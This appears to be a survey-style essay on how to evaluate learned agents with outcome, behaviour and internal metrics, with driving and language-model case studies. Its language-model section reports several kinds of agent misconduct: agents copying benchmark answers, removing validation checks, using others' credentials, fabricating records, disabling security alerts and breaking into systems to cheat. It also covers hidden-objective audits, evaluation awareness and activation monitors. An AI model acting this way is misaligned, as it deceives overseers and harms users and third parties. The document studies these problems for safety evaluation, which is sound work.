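The domain metric was the share of test sequences that ended in the best state. In that state, no more than 5% of people have mild infections, no more than 5% are in hospital, and no more than 5% of households are in severe financial trouble. The researchers tested eight versions of two learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Some versions added uncertainty to the agent's actions, to its information about the town, or to both. These are the results when good masks were plentiful:

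| Algorithm | Mean reward in training | Test sequences ending in the best state |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, uncertain actions and information | 2.940 | 100% |
| DDPG | 2.938 | 100% |
| DDPG, uncertain information | 2.871 | 79% |
| TD3 | 2.853 | 35% |
| The other four | 1.920 to 1.946 | 0% |

Gaur and colleagues argue that mean reward is a poor way to compare algorithms because the values are so close together. In this table, mean reward does rank the top four in the right order, but it doesn't show how large the differences between them are. TD3 reached the best state about a third as often as the top algorithm, although its mean reward is only 3% lower.

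The researchers then ranked the algorithms on five metrics combined, and plain TD3 came first. It did very well on the two metrics that measure how many different situations an algorithm explored during training. Wide exploration may interest researchers who want to improve the algorithm, but it doesn't benefit the town.

The domain metric has its own weaknesses. It allows up to 50 people in hospital at once, while the paper cites 14 beds per 1,000 people as the highest ratio in the world. It also scores only the end of a sequence, so a policy could allow a severe outbreak earlier in the sequence and still count as a success.

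### Time, failures and points

Common domain metrics in robotics include the time a robot takes to finish a task and its failure rate. Average time can mislead if it covers only successful trials, because a robot that succeeds only on the easiest trials will look fast.

Gavenski and colleagues complain that a failure rate is hard to interpret without the causes of the failures. A robot that stops safely in one trial out of ten has the same failure rate as one that drops a glass just as often. The causes also determine what to fix, as in Kress-Gazit and colleagues' energy-bar test.

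The other criticism in the survey is that scores such as coins collected or goals scored are crude when used alone. A football agent that scores two goals may have conceded five, or may have scored both against a goalkeeper stuck in a corner.

### Infractions, time to collision and progress

Driving researchers count *infractions*, such as colliding, running a red light or driving on the pavement, and often report the average distance between them. *Time to collision* is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The calculation assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed and direction, so it does not account for the risk from a parked car about to pull out. *Progress* is how far the car gets along its route.

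An evaluator needs to measure progress as well as infractions and gaps, because a car that never moves commits few infractions and closes no gaps. An evaluator who measured only progress could give a reckless driver an excellent score.

These metrics can be computed without closed-loop driving. For example, a program can check whether the path a policy proposes for a recorded scene would cause a collision. Such a test needs little computation, and researchers have measured how well it and similarly light tests predict what happens when the policy drives. Driving therefore has better evidence than most fields on how model-level metrics relate to domain results.

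### Forty-five models in two towns

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) was the first large comparison. The researchers trained 45 models to imitate an automated driver in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The models differed in network depth, loss function and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. Each model controlled only the steering, while the automated driver's program set the speed.

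The researchers tested each model at up to eleven points in training, first scoring it on recordings and then having it attempt 25 trips. Some tests used the town where the models had trained, and others used a new town in unfamiliar weather. The main measure of driving was the share of trips completed.

They calculated the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not just their order. The table gives its strength in the new town, ignoring the sign:

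| Score on recordings | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| The same, with recordings in which the car is pushed off course and recovers | 0.54 |
| Squared steering error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of wrong choices between left, straight and right, forward camera | 0.65 |
| Share of predictions too far off relative to the correct angle, forward camera | 0.64 |

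Squared error on the forward camera, the most common test at the time, was the weakest predictor. Adding two side cameras nearly doubled the correlation. The side cameras point 30 degrees left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees after drifting off course. A policy that steers well in those images can probably recover from its own mistakes.

Weighting the error by speed, or adding it up over several steps, did not improve the correlation. The researchers had tried these changes because they expected errors at high speed to matter more, and a steady bias to one side to matter more than random wobble.

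The correlations cover only the better half of the models on each score. Narrowing the range this way usually weakens a correlation, so the figures may understate how well the scores would identify very poor models. The correlations are more relevant for choosing between reasonable models.

Models with similar prediction errors could differ greatly in how well they drove. Codevilla and colleagues examined two such models and found that one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The model that crashed had made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which barely affected its average error. Two other models had the same squared error in the new town (0.0066), but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

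The relative error in the last row of the table was a better guide for choosing between models. It counts a prediction as wrong if it is off by more than a set fraction of the correct steering angle, so small errors count when the road is nearly straight but not in a sharp turn. In 12 comparisons that each varied one training choice, the model with the lowest relative error drove best 10 times, compared with 6 times for the model with the lowest squared error.

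The measures of driving were also only partly correlated with each other. Trips completed had a correlation of 0.80 with the average distance covered towards the goal and 0.77 with the distance between infractions. Those last two had a correlation of only 0.44, so a model that got far did not always go long distances between infractions.

### Harder routes and uncertain models

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison under more demanding conditions. Its 82 models controlled speed as well as steering, on 36 CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 kilometres. The main domain metric was the *driving score*, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

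The best scores from 2018 did less well when tested again. The relative error had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score, and the left-straight-right error had a correlation of only 0.22.

Aich and colleagues proposed giving errors more weight when the model is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the model several times on the same image, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. If the predictions varied widely, the errors on that image counted for more. This raised the correlation to 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier metric they tested. Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between several separately trained networks raised it to 0.80 but required more computation.

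Some of this correlation may come from how the researchers obtained their 82 models. Many were copies of the same network with 10% to 30% of its units switched off during the test. Switching off units can make both predictions and driving worse, so the two may be correlated across these models even if the metric is little help in choosing between two intact ones. The researchers also optimised how the metric combines different errors, which gives it an advantage over metrics with nothing to adjust.

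Tests on small physical vehicles gave mixed support. On short indoor routes with traffic lights and toys crossing the vehicle's path, uncertainty-weighted error correlated most strongly with every measure of driving. On longer outdoor routes, plain error in steering and speed predicted the driving score better.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Newer open-loop tests score a proposed path by its likely consequences instead of its distance from a recorded one. In NAVSIM, a policy receives real sensor recordings and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A program checks whether the path leads to a collision or leaves the drivable area, measures time to collision, progress and comfort, and combines the results into one score. The other traffic follows its recorded movements whatever the policy proposes.

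Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results from both tests and found eight driving methods with complete scores on each. The rank correlation can be worked out by hand from those scores:

| Method | NAVSIM score | Rank | Bench2Drive driving score | Rank | d | d² |
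|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With eight methods, ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 48/504 ≈ 0.90. Such a high value would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.002).

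By contrast, displacement error, the distance between the proposed path and the recorded one, did not reliably predict driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two for seven methods, with p = 0.43. The seven pairs of scores printed in the paper give −0.14 instead, because their squared rank differences add up to 64 and 1 − (6 × 64)/(7 × 48) ≈ −0.14. The conclusion is the same with either figure, since a useful error metric would have a correlation close to −1.

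Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score (0.83), followed by staying in the drivable area (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and avoiding collisions (0.45). All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, which leaves little room to tell them apart, so the low correlation does not mean that collisions are unimportant. Comfort scores were all at least 99.9, so they could not help distinguish the methods.

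The ranking of these parts as predictors also depends heavily on one method, SafeDrive, which is the safest of the eight in NAVSIM but loses points in Bench2Drive for driving too slowly. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for collisions rises to 0.67, and staying in the drivable area (0.93) replaces progress (0.89) as the best single predictor.

Eight methods are also a small sample for the composite score. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three more methods with results on both tests. EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score of all, 94.9, but a driving score of only 64.96. AutoVLA has a NAVSIM score of 89.1 and a driving score of 78.84, and DriveDPO scored 90.0 and 62.02. Adding these three lowers the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.63. This eleven-method comparison is less careful than the original, which excluded methods known to have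 used different versions in the two tests.

All three added methods received further training after learning to imitate drivers. Yang and colleagues note that researchers often use the NAVSIM score as the reward in such training. A domain metric used this way is no longer an independent check, because the agent may learn to raise the score without driving better. The metric may also stop distinguishing between methods. In the survey's list, 14 of the 21 methods with a score on the original version of NAVSIM score between 90.0 and 91.7.

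Aich and colleagues also tested NAVSIM's score on their own CARLA models, and it predicted driving performance less well than their uncertainty-weighted error. Their models were variations on one design, while the eight published methods differ in many ways. A score that separates very different methods may be less useful for choosing between similar ones.

### Why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree

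Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give four structural reasons for the disagreement. One is that the two tests put the policy in different situations, since its errors can compound only in a closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that drives slightly too slowly. It loses about 2% of its progress score over four seconds in NAVSIM, but on a full route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time. They did not measure how often this happens, but the benefit of side cameras in the 2018 study fits this explanation.

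Open-loop tests can also penalise good driving that differs from the recording. At a junction without a protected turn, a driver may reasonably wait, creep forward or go, but the recording contains only one of these. The tests can also score bad driving as highly as good driving, because a path one lane to the left of the recorded path and a path one lane to the right can be equally far from it, even if only one of them hits another car. NAVSIM avoids much of this problem by checking for collisions directly, which probably helps explain why it predicts driving better than displacement error does.

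The third reason is missing feedback. Displacement error includes no penalty for breaking traffic rules, and in a recording nobody responds to what the policy does. If a policy cuts in front of another car in NAVSIM, that car continues along its recorded path, whereas in Bench2Drive it may brake or swerve and cause a new problem. Recorded traffic can also make a very cautious policy look better than it is, because the policy never has to find a gap among drivers who respond to it.

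Displacement error and scene completion can rank driving models differently even when other traffic does not react to them. In *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models drove through CARLA copies of 15 real junctions while the other traffic repeated its recorded movements. VAD had the lowest average displacement error, 0.89 metres, and completed 35% of its scenes, while UniAD had an error of 1.08 metres and completed 47%.

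Displacement error still identified the worst driving models in that study. AD-MLP, which uses the car's own past motion instead of camera images, had an error of 8.36 metres and completed 1% of its scenes. Similar models had done well on displacement error in older recordings of mostly simple driving. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests are more informative when the recorded situations are difficult and varied.

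The fourth reason is that a closed-loop result depends on more than the policy. A *controller* turns the proposed path into steering, throttle and braking, and the simulator's physics and random events affect what happens next. In *DriveE2E*, a version of the TCP model that predicted a path completed 25.5% of its scenes, while a version that predicted the controls directly completed 3%. Results also vary between runs of the same model, by about 5 points of driving score according to Wang and colleagues, which is more than the gap between several neighbouring methods in the table above.

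The scoring rules can also change a result. Hydra-NeXt has a driving score of 73.86 under Bench2Drive's usual rules and 65.89 under an alternative set that deducts points for slow driving and allows less time. Whether slow driving is a fault depends on what road users want, and evaluators decide this when they choose the rules.

### Causes of success and new conditions

A domain metric records a result without explaining it. In *DriveE2E*, UniAD completed every scene that required stopping at a red light, while VAD completed 23% of them. The results show that VAD fails in most of these scenes, but not whether it misses the lights or detects them and brakes too late. They also don't show whether UniAD responds to the lights or stops because the cars ahead have stopped. An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations for UniAD's success with a perturbation test that keeps the light red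 and removes the other cars.

Good results in one set of conditions may also fail to carry over to another. Guan and colleagues point out that closed-loop simulation alone cannot show that a policy will work on real roads, where rare events occur that nobody put in the simulator. Performance can drop even within one simulator. In the 2018 study, two models each completed 92% of their trips in the town where they had trained, but in the new town one completed 56% and the other 8%.

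## Language-model agents: task results, transcripts and internals

A language-model agent acts by writing text. A program called a *harness* gives the model its instructions, carries out its commands, such as running code or searching the web, and adds the results to the model's next input. All three kinds of metric apply to these agents, but judging whether their work is useful is often harder than detecting a car crash.

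### Loss, transcripts and usable work

The basic prediction metric is log loss on held-out text. It is the cross-entropy from behavioural cloning, with the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in place of the teacher's action. It is also an open-loop score, because each prediction continues text that someone else wrote. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) warns that a model can have a good loss on reference answers and still write poor answers of its own, and therefore advises judging a model by the text it generates. Representation metrics, such as a probe's accuracy, work as they did for the Sokoban agent.

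A *transcript* is the record of a rollout. It contains the agent's messages, commands and results, and often the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Behaviour metrics include the success rate and anything an evaluator can count in the transcripts, such as the number of searches. Domain metrics measure whether the person who asked for the work could use it. For a programming task, they might include whether the project's maintainers accepted the agent's code, or how many minutes somebody spent repairing it.

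Model-level metrics leave out the harness, which can change the results considerably. Verma tested a search agent with several descriptions of its search tool, without changing the model's weights. The best description raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average, while the model's loss on any fixed text stayed the same. In another experiment, Verma raised the agent's limit to four turns per question. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on questions that need several searches. Verma attributes this to the old limit cutting the agent off before it could finish, but training also continued during the experiment, so the new limit may not explain the whole gain.

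### Code that passes its tests and code a maintainer would accept

Many programming benchmarks score an agent by running tests on its code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared these scores with a reviewer's judgement.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, as an agent in a basic harness on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, had originally spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task. The agent could not see the tests, which came from the human developers' solutions. Its code passed all of them in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

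The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project's code. None was ready to merge into the project. The table shows how often they found each kind of problem:

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
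| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Code that passed the tests had errors in the main function much less often, as it should. The other problems were about as common whether or not the code passed, so the test results were of little use for detecting them.

Even so, the changes that passed were useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one acceptable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original tasks took on average. These are rough estimates by METR's researchers, not the projects' maintainers. Both projects have unusually strict standards, so the same code might be acceptable in a small private program.

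Four passing runs are also a very small sample. None of the four changes was acceptable, but the Wilson interval still allows a true acceptance rate of up to 49%. A larger study was needed to tell whether passing code is almost never acceptable or acceptable about half the time.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that study. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark uses tests to score solutions to 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR told them to ignore any missing tests.

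The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the models' scores, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

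Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so acceptance is itself a noisy metric. Most of the disagreement seems to have been over finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. When METR counted every change that reached this lower standard as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussy reviewing doesn't fully explain the gap. However, some maintainers may have recognised human changes that their project had already merged, which would have raised the 68% and made the adjusted gap look too large.

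GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of problems (61 and 60), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker. Successive Claude models also improved in different ways. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of changes that passed rose from 30 to 51, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not properly solve the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, test results barely changed (60 and 63), and most of the improvement was in code quality.

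METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the flaws. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents. Test scores were still informative, since code that failed the tests was very rarely acceptable. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 of the problems and found a valid change for only one of them.

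An earlier METR trial measured usefulness more directly, by timing experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers were slower with AI tools, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified unaided. METR suggests the gap between code passing tests and being accepted makes this result slightly less surprising.

### Search agents with equal accuracy

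Language-model agents can also earn equal scores with different strategies, as Cherep and colleagues warn. Verma describes two versions of an agent trained to answer factual questions with a search tool. They had the same exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that match the reference answer, but one answered from the search results while the other ignored the search tool and answered from what the model had memorised in training. Accuracy therefore did not identify, in the sense defined earlier, whether an agent used the evidence available to it.

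The training reward helps explain how this can happen. At first, Verma rewarded only correct answers, which gave the agent no reason to search when it could guess. Giving partial credit made training more stable, but the agent still answered from memory when it should have searched, and sometimes searched without using what it found.

Verma proposes four behaviour metrics that an evaluator can compute from the transcripts:

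- *grounding*, whether the retrieved text supports the answer
- *search effectiveness*, whether the queries found relevant passages
- *efficiency*, how many searches the agent made
- *refinement*, whether the agent changed its query after a search failed

These metrics would easily separate the two agents, because one of them never searches. They would be less useful for detecting an agent that searches but ignores the results. Such an agent could retrieve a page containing the right answer but answer from memory, and its answer would still count as grounded. An evaluator could detect this with a perturbation test, changing a name or date in the retrieved page and checking whether the agent's answer changes too.

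Verma argues that only the agent that searches will cope with questions about facts it has not memorised. This is very plausible, but Verma gives no figures for the two agents on such questions. Answering from memory is faster for well-known facts that never change, and may be just as reliable, but it is useless for this morning's train times. If the task covers both kinds of question, the agent that answers from memory is not competent at it, however well it scores on a test of well-known facts.

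### Shortcuts in transcripts

Transcripts can also show that a success did not come from the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure. While checking the runs for its 2025 study, METR discovered several in which the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded these runs from its results, although the tests alone would have counted them as successes.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report similar behaviour in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran agents more than 20,000 times across nine benchmarks and used a language model to help inspect the logs. Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Others misused credit cards while booking flights. Searching for the benchmark can make a score too high, and misusing a credit card can do harm that the score does not reflect.

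Whether a shortcut is a fault depends on the task. A developer who finds an existing fix for a bug saves time, and an agent that does the same may be doing what its user wants. However, its success is evidence that it can find fixes, and little evidence that it could write one for a bug nobody has solved.

Some shortcuts are hard to defend however the task is described. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which AI agents repeatedly alter a task to try to provoke bad behaviour in another model. In these audits, some models removed validation checks that blocked their progress, used other people's credentials, or made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. A user who saw only the finished work might have been satisfied with it.

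Evaluators increasingly use AI systems to review transcripts because there are too many for people to read them all. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Deliberate underperformance matters for measuring competence because it makes a model's score understate what the model can do.

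These reviews depend on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is concerned that models will do this less as they become more capable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Transcripts will still include the commands a model runs and their results, but may omit its reasons for running them.

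### Searching for a hidden objective

Internal evidence could fill part of this gap, if investigators can find more with it than they can by questioning the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up a contest on this question in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the secret aim of pleasing *reward models*, the networks that score a model's answers during training. They trained it on documents describing invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases and to avoid revealing its aim. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents.

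Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data all discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not discover it.

The contest shows that a team can uncover a hidden objective, but it provides only limited evidence for internal methods. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, which the fourth lacked, and the data included documents describing the biases the model exploited. The successful teams searched the data and questioned the model as well as studying its activations. With only four teams and two differences in access, the result cannot show how much the activations contributed.

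Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI investigators, which can repeat the same audit with different tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too readily to the user. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped the investigator, but the investigator did best with tools that use only the model's replies. The most effective of these had another language model write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

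Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the investigator succeed. An investigator has to decide when to use a tool, recognise the important part of its output and follow up on it. A representation metric can therefore be accurate and still add little to an evaluation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a newer internal tool, which consists of two copies of a language model trained together. The first copy describes a set of activations in ordinary words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activations. AI investigators with this tool outperformed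 the baselines on a benchmark where they had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without the training data.

The two results are compatible, because the studies tested different tools on different models. A description in words may also be easier for an AI investigator to use than a list of active components, which could narrow the gap between a tool's accuracy and its usefulness. However, the training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. A fluent description could be partly wrong and still help the second copy reconstruct the activations, so investigators need to confirm what it suggests in some other way.

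### Knowing about the test

Recent *system cards*, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks, use both behavioural and internal evidence. One problem that needs both is *evaluation awareness*, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently.

While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model often said it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to ordinary use. Researchers reran some of the tests while suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and certain kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The first tests had therefore somewhat overstated how well the model would behave when it did not suspect a test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites this work as an influential example of what research on internals can contribute.

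In that case the model's own remarks had alerted the researchers, but a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave fewer such clues. During its pre-release audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to describe the model's activations. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test, although nothing it wrote in the transcript suggested this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, including changing the prompt and examining the activations in other ways.

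A model may behave better or worse when it recognises a test, so detecting that recognition does not show how its behaviour will change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better in some tests when it thought it was being watched. But in an OpenAI study of whether models respect warnings, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is about. For instance, a model that thinks a warning is merely an obstacle in a puzzle might reasonably try to get round it.

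Models that scored better on OpenAI's test tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though it did not accurately predict how often they would ignore a warning.

To make tests harder to recognise, OpenAI also takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue them from the same point. When the task requires tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. A model can therefore take an action the original agent never took and receive a plausible result, which the recorded traffic in NAVSIM does not allow. But the simulated responses may contain inconsistencies that reveal the test, and models are getting better at detecting them.

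Observing agents at work avoids this problem and can uncover failures that nobody thought to test for. One OpenAI agent was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It took this to include automatic notifications and switched off security alerts. However, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and OpenAI's monitors can miss them. OpenAI concludes that fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits provide stronger evidence together than any one alone. All three are mainly behavioural, so this conclusion supports combining several behaviour metrics more directly than it supports adding internal ones.

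### Monitors that read activations

Developers also want to catch bad behaviour while an agent is working. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, trained probes to detect the signal quickly enough to monitor agents as they run. Its example of the behaviour it wants to catch is from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation.

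A probe can be useful for monitoring if its signal reliably appears during reward hacking and rarely at other times, whatever the signal represents. Monitoring doesn't depend on the title's stronger claim that models "know" they are cheating. To show that the signal causes the cheating, an evaluator would need to intervene on it, as with the edits to the Sokoban agent's plans.

Anthropic already monitors the internals of models in production. In the update of December 3, 2026, Lindsey explains that its interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of the production monitors, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

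The team also uses internal evidence to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. The transcript usually shows what the agent did, and the researchers examine the agent's activations to find out which features of the situation led it to act that way.

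## The argument for using all three kinds, premise by premise

Gavenski and colleagues recommend combining model metrics with behaviour and domain metrics "for a more complete conclusion". They base the recommendation on the weaknesses of individual metrics, such as the instability of saliency maps, but do not test it. A direct test would give groups of evaluators different metrics for the same policies, then compare how well each group predicted what the policies did next. The audits of language models with hidden objectives come closest to this test, but they compared tools for finding a planted fault rather than kinds of metric.

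Common practice is much narrower. In the default protocol that the survey describes, researchers train a policy, run it for 5 to 100 episodes, and calculate its average reward and normalised performance. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) compares all its methods on the same two behaviour metrics.

The survey's recommendation is modest, since a conclusion can be incomplete and still be right. A bolder claim is that no conclusion about a learned policy is safe until the evaluator has consulted all three kinds. The argument for it runs as follows:

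1. A conclusion about a policy is about its competence, which covers more situations than any set of trials.
2. Each kind of metric, used alone, gives the same score to some competent and some incompetent policies.
3. The three kinds fail in different ways, so together they rule out more explanations of a good score.
4. A sound conclusion therefore needs all three.

### Premise 1: conclusions go beyond the trials

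In measurement theory, a *construct* is a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models, which evaluators have to infer from scores. Competence is also a construct, because a robot's record of loading 95 of 100 dishwashers correctly does not cover the plates and kitchens that nobody tried.

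A buyer might object that only outcomes matter. A warehouse that pays a robotics firm for each parcel sorted correctly has little reason to care how the robot would handle furniture. A regulator might want only the number of crashes per million kilometres.

However, buyers and regulators use past outcomes to make decisions about future ones. The record is a good guide while conditions stay the same, but a software update, a new city or a change in the parcels can make it less relevant. Using the example of automated driving, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that the conclusions a record can support depend on how people defined failures and logged and reported events. If operators report only crashes that cause injuries, for example, a fall in reports does not show that near misses have become rarer.

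*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions prepare a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim about a system. The provider would supply evidence of what the system can do, and the organisation using the system would have to justify relying on it in its own setting.

The premise therefore holds for most decisions, but some conclusions go only slightly beyond the trials. The warehouse's managers can reasonably expect next week's results to resemble last month's if the robot, the parcels and the building are unchanged. For that, they need a long record of outcomes and a way to notice changes, and they may never need to examine the robot's network.

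### Premise 2: each kind can give equal scores to unequal policies

Cherep and colleagues describe two negotiators who win the same discount for their clients, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Behavioural scientists call this *equifinality*, meaning that different behaviour leads to the same outcome. Examples among learned agents are the replayed recording in MountainCar and the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

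Domain metrics have the same limitation. UniAD's perfect record at red lights doesn't show whether it responds to the lights or only to the cars ahead.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, give a clear demonstration for prediction metrics. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, correct strings were properly nested and incorrect ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them by checking the nesting or just by counting.

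All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. Some networks applied the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A small group classified these strings by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they had not relied on for familiar strings. These networks are classifiers rather than agents, but the experiment shows that near-perfect held-out accuracy can be compatible with at least three rules.

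A possible objection to the premise is that sufficiently varied behavioural tests could identify everything that matters. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports this objection by proving that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The paper also gives a procedure for recovering this model from the agent's policy. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals.

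The theorem assumes that the agent performs well across the whole set of goals, but an evaluator can test only some of them. It also concerns what information a policy contains, not how the policy produces its actions, so a lookup table that made the same choices would yield the same model.

Still, the objection is right in principle about competence, because an evaluator who could test a policy in every condition the task covers would need no other evidence. But finding rare faults takes many tests. If a fault appears in one run in 10,000, then 1,000 random test runs will miss it about 90% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Internal evidence can make the search much shorter, as it did for the taxi-route model by showing when the model's position signal was weakest.

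### Premise 3: different kinds rule out different explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach asks why scientists trust a result more when they obtain it in different ways. In one example, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water in 1827. He repeated the observation with other kinds of pollen, which ruled out the shape of the first grains as the cause. He then used powdered minerals, which ruled out a living force. The experiments were otherwise similar. On Schupbach's account, new evidence is usefully different if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier evidence did not.

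By this standard, using three kinds of metric does not guarantee useful variety. Suppose an evaluator tests a CoinRun agent only on levels that end with a coin. The evaluator measures how often the agent's moves match a good player's, how accurately a probe predicts the coin's position, and the agent's return. An agent that simply runs to the end could do well on all three. Moving the coin would reveal this flaw, although it adds only another behaviour metric.

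An older account, from the philosopher William Wimsatt, is that methods should have independent chances of failing. If each of *n* methods misleads with probability *p*, the probability that they all mislead together is

P(all mislead) = pⁿ

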